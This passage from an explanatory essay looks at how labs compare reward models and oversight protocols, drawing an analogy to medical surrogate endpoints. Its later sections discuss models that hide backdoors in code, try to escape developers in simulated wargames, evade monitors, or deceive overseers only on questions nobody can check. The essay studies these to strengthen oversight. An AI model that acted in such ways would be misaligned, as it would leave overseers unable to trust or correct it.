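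Ma and colleagues found correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 using six reward models. With so few models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. They describe their correlations as strong, and the correlations are higher than those of the two older benchmarks they tested. Measuring each reward model's accuracy on roughly 800 to 1,100 pairs in each of three subject areas made the accuracies precise without reducing the uncertainty that comes from comparing only six models.

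### Who decides which policy is better?

Each of these experiments needed a stand-in for the truth, and changing it can change the winner. When Shang and colleagues compared the trained policies by ArmoRM's scores, training with one Llama-based reward model gave the best result for three of the four policies, but it came first for none when a GPT judge compared each trained policy with its original version. For the Llama 3B policy, the best result under the GPT judge came from training with RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest published RewardBench 2 score of the 13 reward models. ArmoRM is also built on Llama, so it may give high scores to some of the same responses as other reward models from that family, a form of the congeniality bias described earlier.

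Standard tests with checkable answers avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what a lab wants from its policy. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, training with the reward model that had the highest new score raised the policy's average over eight tests from 53.9 to 61.7. The whole gain came from three tests of general conversation and writing, which model judges usually score. Scores on the other five tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions, fell slightly, so a lab that cared mainly about mathematics might have preferred to skip the training.

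A lab can use benchmark accuracy to discard the worst reward models, then train its own policy briefly with each of the rest. It should save several versions of the policy from each run, because a reward model that gives the best results early on may be the first to make the policy worse. The lab can't see a later decline in a short run, so it also needs to check the policy throughout the full run with a measure that wasn't used to train it.

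## Does a ranking found on checkable tasks hold on uncheckable ones?

If debate beats a single judge on programming problems, it may also beat it on research reports that nobody can grade. The programming results can't establish this, however many problems the lab uses, because

lead on the real task = lead on the test task + change in the lead between tasks

More test cases give a more precise estimate of a method's lead on the checkable task, but no information about how much that lead changes between tasks. To learn that, the lab has to compare the methods in several domains, and it still has to assume that the real task resembles them.

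### How far a lead carries over to a new domain

Suppose method A beats method B by 2 points on average over eight domains, such as law, medicine and programming. A's lead varies between domains with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the lab has tested enough cases in each domain to know that these differences are real. If leads follow a normal distribution and the new domain is a random draw from the same population, A's expected lead there is 2 points, with a standard deviation of

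√(3² + 3²/8) ≈ 3.18

The second term under the root accounts for the lab's uncertainty about the true average. A wins in the new domain unless its lead falls more than 2/3.18, or 0.63, standard deviations below the expected value, so its chance of winning is about 74%.

| Domains tested | Chance that A is better on average | Chance that A is better in the next domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 71% |
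| 8 | 97% | 74% |
| 32 | Over 99.9% | 74% |

With an average lead of 2 points, testing unlimited domains would raise the probability that A wins in the next one only to 75%. To be 95% sure after testing eight domains, the lab would need an average lead of about 5.2 points. A is still the better choice with a lead of 2, because its expected selection regret in the new domain is 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for B.

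If the lab had tested few cases per domain, some of the measured variation between domains would be noise. For example, if each measured lead had a standard error of 2 points, the real standard deviation would be √(9 − 4), or about 2.2, and A's chance of winning would be 79%. Testing more cases per domain would give a better estimate of the real variation but wouldn't reduce it.

The main problem is that an uncheckable domain may not be a random draw from the same population as the lab's eight domains. The lab chose those eight because someone could check the answers, and A's lead may depend on being able to check them. In the programming experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a critic could give the judge an input that made the program fail. A critic of a research report may have no such evidence to offer. If this reduced A's lead by 3 points on uncheckable tasks, A's expected lead would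 be −1 and A's chance of winning would be 38%. The lab can't estimate that reduction directly from its eight domains because they are all checkable.

The lab can still check whether A's lead shrinks as the answers get harder to check. If it does, the lab should expect less of A on its reports. Leads can shrink a lot even between tasks with known answers. Debate's advantage over a judge working alone mostly disappeared once the judge could see all the evidence, and a weak-to-strong method that had worked on small models brought no significant gain on a production model.

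### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use a surrogate, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

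The best-known case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so one would expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this only in patients whose extra beats had decreased when they were first given one of the study drugs. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7% of the 730 patients who then took encainide or flecainide died within an average of 10 months, compared with 3.0% of the 725 who took a placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *final report cast study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

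The same thing can happen when a lab compares two agents. Suppose it trains agent B with a method that rewards thorough source lists and agent A with one that doesn't.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a thorough source list | 40% | 80% |
| Share of those that are sound | 80% | 65% |
| Share of the other reports that are sound | 50% | 35% |
| Share of all reports that are sound | 62% | 59% |

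For both agents, a report with a thorough source list is 30 percentage points more likely to be sound. B writes such lists twice as often, which should raise its share of sound reports by 12 points. But B puts less work into the analysis, which makes its reports 15 points less likely to be sound, whether or not the list is thorough. A lab that chose by source lists would pick the worse agent, even though the lists help to tell each agent's sound reports from its unsound ones.

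A proxy for choosing between methods has to predict differences between methods as well as the quality of single outputs. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction for cancer trials in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. A surrogate works at the patient level if patients with better readings have better outcomes. It works at the trial level if treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Researchers can test the first in any group of patients, but testing the second requires several randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

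A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting how well a treatment works. Drugs given before surgery eliminate the tumour in some breast cancer patients. In a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, these patients relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. Yet a treatment's effect on how often tumours disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death. In a different group of breast cancer patients, survival without relapse was a much better surrogate for overall survival. A treatment's effect on it explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival across eight trials, after the exclusion of one outlier.

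Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can work for patients and fail for treatments:

- The treatment may also affect survival in some other way, as when a drug shrinks tumours but is toxic.
- Something else may affect both the surrogate and survival. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both, whatever the treatment.
- Doctors may react to the surrogate. If they treat patients more aggressively when the tumour remains, those patients may catch up.

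The second reason applies to model judges. Agents write better reports on easy questions, and judges probably give those reports higher scores. A judge's scores can therefore correlate with true quality across reports even if training on those scores doesn't improve quality.

A lab that compares its judge's scores with expert verdicts on 5,000 reports from one agent has done only the patient-level test. The trial-level test requires many methods whose true worth the lab knows. The experiments that compared reward models by the policies they trained are trial-level tests, but most of them included too few reward models.

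Even a surrogate that passes the trial-level test may stop working later. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time until the disease gets worse explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival across 10 trials, but 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link can weaken as more treatments become available to patients whose disease has worsened, and warn that a surrogate validated on older drugs may fail for a drug that works in a new way. Similarly, a benchmark that predicts which reward model trains the best policy might not work for comparing reward models with debate.

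Statisticians have worked out when a surrogate is safe to use. A positive association with the outcome isn't enough, as *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) notes in its summary of this research. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions under which researchers can use what they learned about the surrogate in an earlier study to predict whether a treatment helps or harms in a new trial that doesn't measure the outcome. According to *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), existing methods generally assume that patients with the same treatment and the same surrogate reading have the same average outcome in both studies. In the example with two agents, the four percentages in the middle rows of the table would have to be the same on the uncheckable task.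 The lab can't verify this because it doesn't know which reports on that task are sound.

Negative results can also fail to carry over. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argue that doctors applied the heartbeat trial's result too widely. Nearly four fifths of its patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and most had weakened hearts, but doctors then avoided flecainide in many other kinds of heart disease. In one later comparison of patients with stable coronary disease, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of similar patients on another class of drugs. The comparison was not randomised, so the difference may not be due to the drugs. Another study found worse results for flecainide's class of drugs in patients with blocked arteries. A lab that rejects debate because it failed on school maths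 could also be applying a negative result too widely.

### Does the best protocol change as models get stronger?

Uncheckable tasks may also involve a larger gap in ability between the overseer and the model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the overseer's chance of success depends on this gap. They used four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and another tries to stop it:

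- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one hidden killer among them.
- In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters count as the evaders.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a harmful function in a program and an inspector tries to notice it.
- In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from its developer in a simulated story and a monitor tries to prevent it.

Each model got a rating for overseeing and a rating for evading oversight in each game. These were Elo ratings, which come from chess and translate differences in skill into chances of winning:

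overseer's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with a 200-point rating advantage succeeds 76% of the time. Engels and colleagues then checked how these ratings rose with a model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. Chatbot Arena ratings are based on people's votes between chatbots' answers.

The last column of the table shows the estimated success rate when the most capable model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The estimate assumes the lab can use a chain of models, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each would both succeed 49% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the highest success rate.

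| Game | What happens as models get more capable | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, evaders faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers improve, evaders hardly do | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap grew. Elasky and colleagues cite the study as finding that debate had the highest success rate of the protocols tested. But the games are different tasks, so the table doesn't show that a lab should replace code inspection with debate. Debate's success rate is also barely better than chance, since a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. In the other games, an overseer who acts at random almost never wins.

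These estimates extrapolate beyond the data, since the models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377 and no two were 400 points apart. The estimates also assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line, but Engels and colleagues expect it to level off eventually. They saw this in a simple counting game, where skill stopped rising once models had found the winning strategy. The trend in Backdoor Code may not last either. Stronger models won more often there because more of their hidden functions worked. Inspectors were just as likely to catch a working hidden function when a stronger model had written it.

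The study suggests how the order of two protocols could change. Suppose the overseer stays the same while the overseen model improves. Under protocol X, the overseen model starts 200 rating points below the overseer and gains 1 point for every point of general ability. Under protocol Y, it starts level with the overseer and gains a quarter of a point for every point of general ability.

| Gap in general ability | Success with X | Success with Y |
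|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 50% |
| 200 | 50% | 43% |
| 400 | 24% | 36% |

A lab that tested both protocols only at a gap of 200 would choose X, which becomes the worse protocol once the gap passes about 267. Testing at several gaps would show that X's lead shrinks as the gap grows.

Engels and colleagues didn't compare rival protocols on the same task, so their results don't show whether such reversals happen in practice. Other experiments at least show that one protocol's lead over another can change. In Khan's experiments, stronger consultants made judges less accurate because, as Recchia and colleagues explain, judges agreed with them more often. Debate's lead over a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time should therefore grow as consultants get stronger.

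A lab can't predict debate's lead over consultancy just from how much stronger its agent is than its judge. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, two debaters outscored their judges by about 9 points on the programming problems. Debate clearly beat consultancy for one of these pairs but not for the other, and it had no lead for a third pair, whose gap was 13 points. On the logic puzzles, debate's lead was about as large with a gap of 32 points as with one of 50.

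### The dispute over sandwiching

Sandwiching needs experts who can check the model's work, but Cotra argues that we can also learn from it about models that surpass those experts. If a technique works in several domains and for overseers of different ability, without drawing on the experts' knowledge, Cotra sees no particular reason why it would stop working when models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Researchers could then do most of the development while experts can still check the results. The argument is reasonable for small steps, but less reassuring for models far beyond any expert.

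Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commenting on a draft of Cotra's proposal, warned that an experiment might succeed only because the model can't yet predict human psychology in detail, or because training hasn't pushed it very hard to satisfy its overseers. The situations the model faces later may also differ from those in the test, partly because a powerful AI changes the world around it. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list the conditions in their experiment that its success might depend on.

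Yudkowsky did see some value in the design. Researchers can try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check whether it worked. The check is useful only if researchers don't try too many times, because with enough attempts some method will pass by luck or by fooling the checkers too, which is another example of the winner's curse.

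Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI at the time, worried that researchers would find tricks for particular tasks. People who work on the game of Go learn a lot about AI if they use general methods, but very little if they use methods specific to Go. Cotra agreed that researchers should look for general techniques and treat each task as a case study.

Some readers of the published post doubted that the tasks represent the hardest problems. One thought the most likely failure was a system that looks good to its human supervisors without being good. This reader compared the non-expert to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but needs a lawyer to write it, and said that even after centuries of practice, such pairs write worse contracts than an owner who also knew the law would. Cotra agreed that looking good without being good is a major danger, but expected that attempts to solve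 sandwiching problems could lead directly to better methods.

Another reader pointed out that people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice, while they disagree about many ethical questions. An experiment on medical advice therefore can't show how a protocol performs when experts have no common standard.

The most serious objection is that a model might mislead its overseer only on questions it believes nobody can answer. It would behave exactly like an honest model on every checkable task, so the tests would show only how well each protocol catches honest mistakes. Testing on eight hundred domains instead of eight would reveal no more about deception. The 74% calculation doesn't apply to such a model, because it treats the change between tasks as random, while the model chooses where to change its behaviour.

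Cotra concedes that the proposed experiments aren't designed to solve this problem, but gives three replies. First, most other research in 2021 didn't address it directly either. Second, less harmful forms of deception would probably appear first, and researchers could study them. Third, a significant part of the risk comes from more ordinary failures, which sandwiching is better suited to address. The second reply is the weakest, since it works only if researchers notice the early deception.

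Yudkowsky and Hubinger put more hope in research on what models compute internally, which might reveal deception even on a question whose answer nobody knows. But Hubinger thought a model already trying to trick the tools used in this research would probably succeed. He therefore thought researchers should use the tools during training, to avoid producing a deceptive model.

### Testing with and without deception

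*Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* proposes assessing each protocol in two settings, one that assumes models aren't scheming against their overseers and one that assumes they are. A lab then chooses a protocol according to how much weight it gives each setting.

For example, suppose protocol X catches 80% of wrong reports from honest models and 30% from deceptive ones, while protocol Y catches 72% and 60%. If p is the probability that the model is deceptive, and a missed error is equally bad in both cases, Y is better when

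30p > 8(1 − p)

This holds when p is above about 21%. Errors that a model hides on purpose probably do more harm than honest ones, so the lab should switch to Y at a lower probability than that.

Checkable and uncheckable tasks may also favour different families of methods. One researcher who commented on the proposal expects some scalable oversight techniques to work against models that try to subvert them, but expects no weak-to-strong technique to do so. A deceptive student could answer correctly wherever researchers can check it and mislead them elsewhere, so a high score in an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment would be weak evidence that the method works on uncheckable tasks.

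For the setting without deception, the proposal suggests testing on checkable tasks that are as hard as the real one. Designing secure cryptography, for instance, may be about as difficult as AI safety research, but people have made more progress on it and can judge the results better. A lab could run sandwiching experiments on such tasks with the same model it plans to deploy, so it wouldn't have to extrapolate from weaker models. It would still have to assume that the ranking carries over from one subject to another. The test also wouldn't rule out deception, because a model could probably tell cryptography from safety research and behave well only on the former.

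To compare protocols when models may deceive, researchers can have a model try to defeat each one on tasks with known answers. The result depends on how well that model deceives. Engels and colleagues only prompted their models to evade oversight, and they note that training them to evade it would be more realistic. They couldn't train all of their models this way because many were proprietary.
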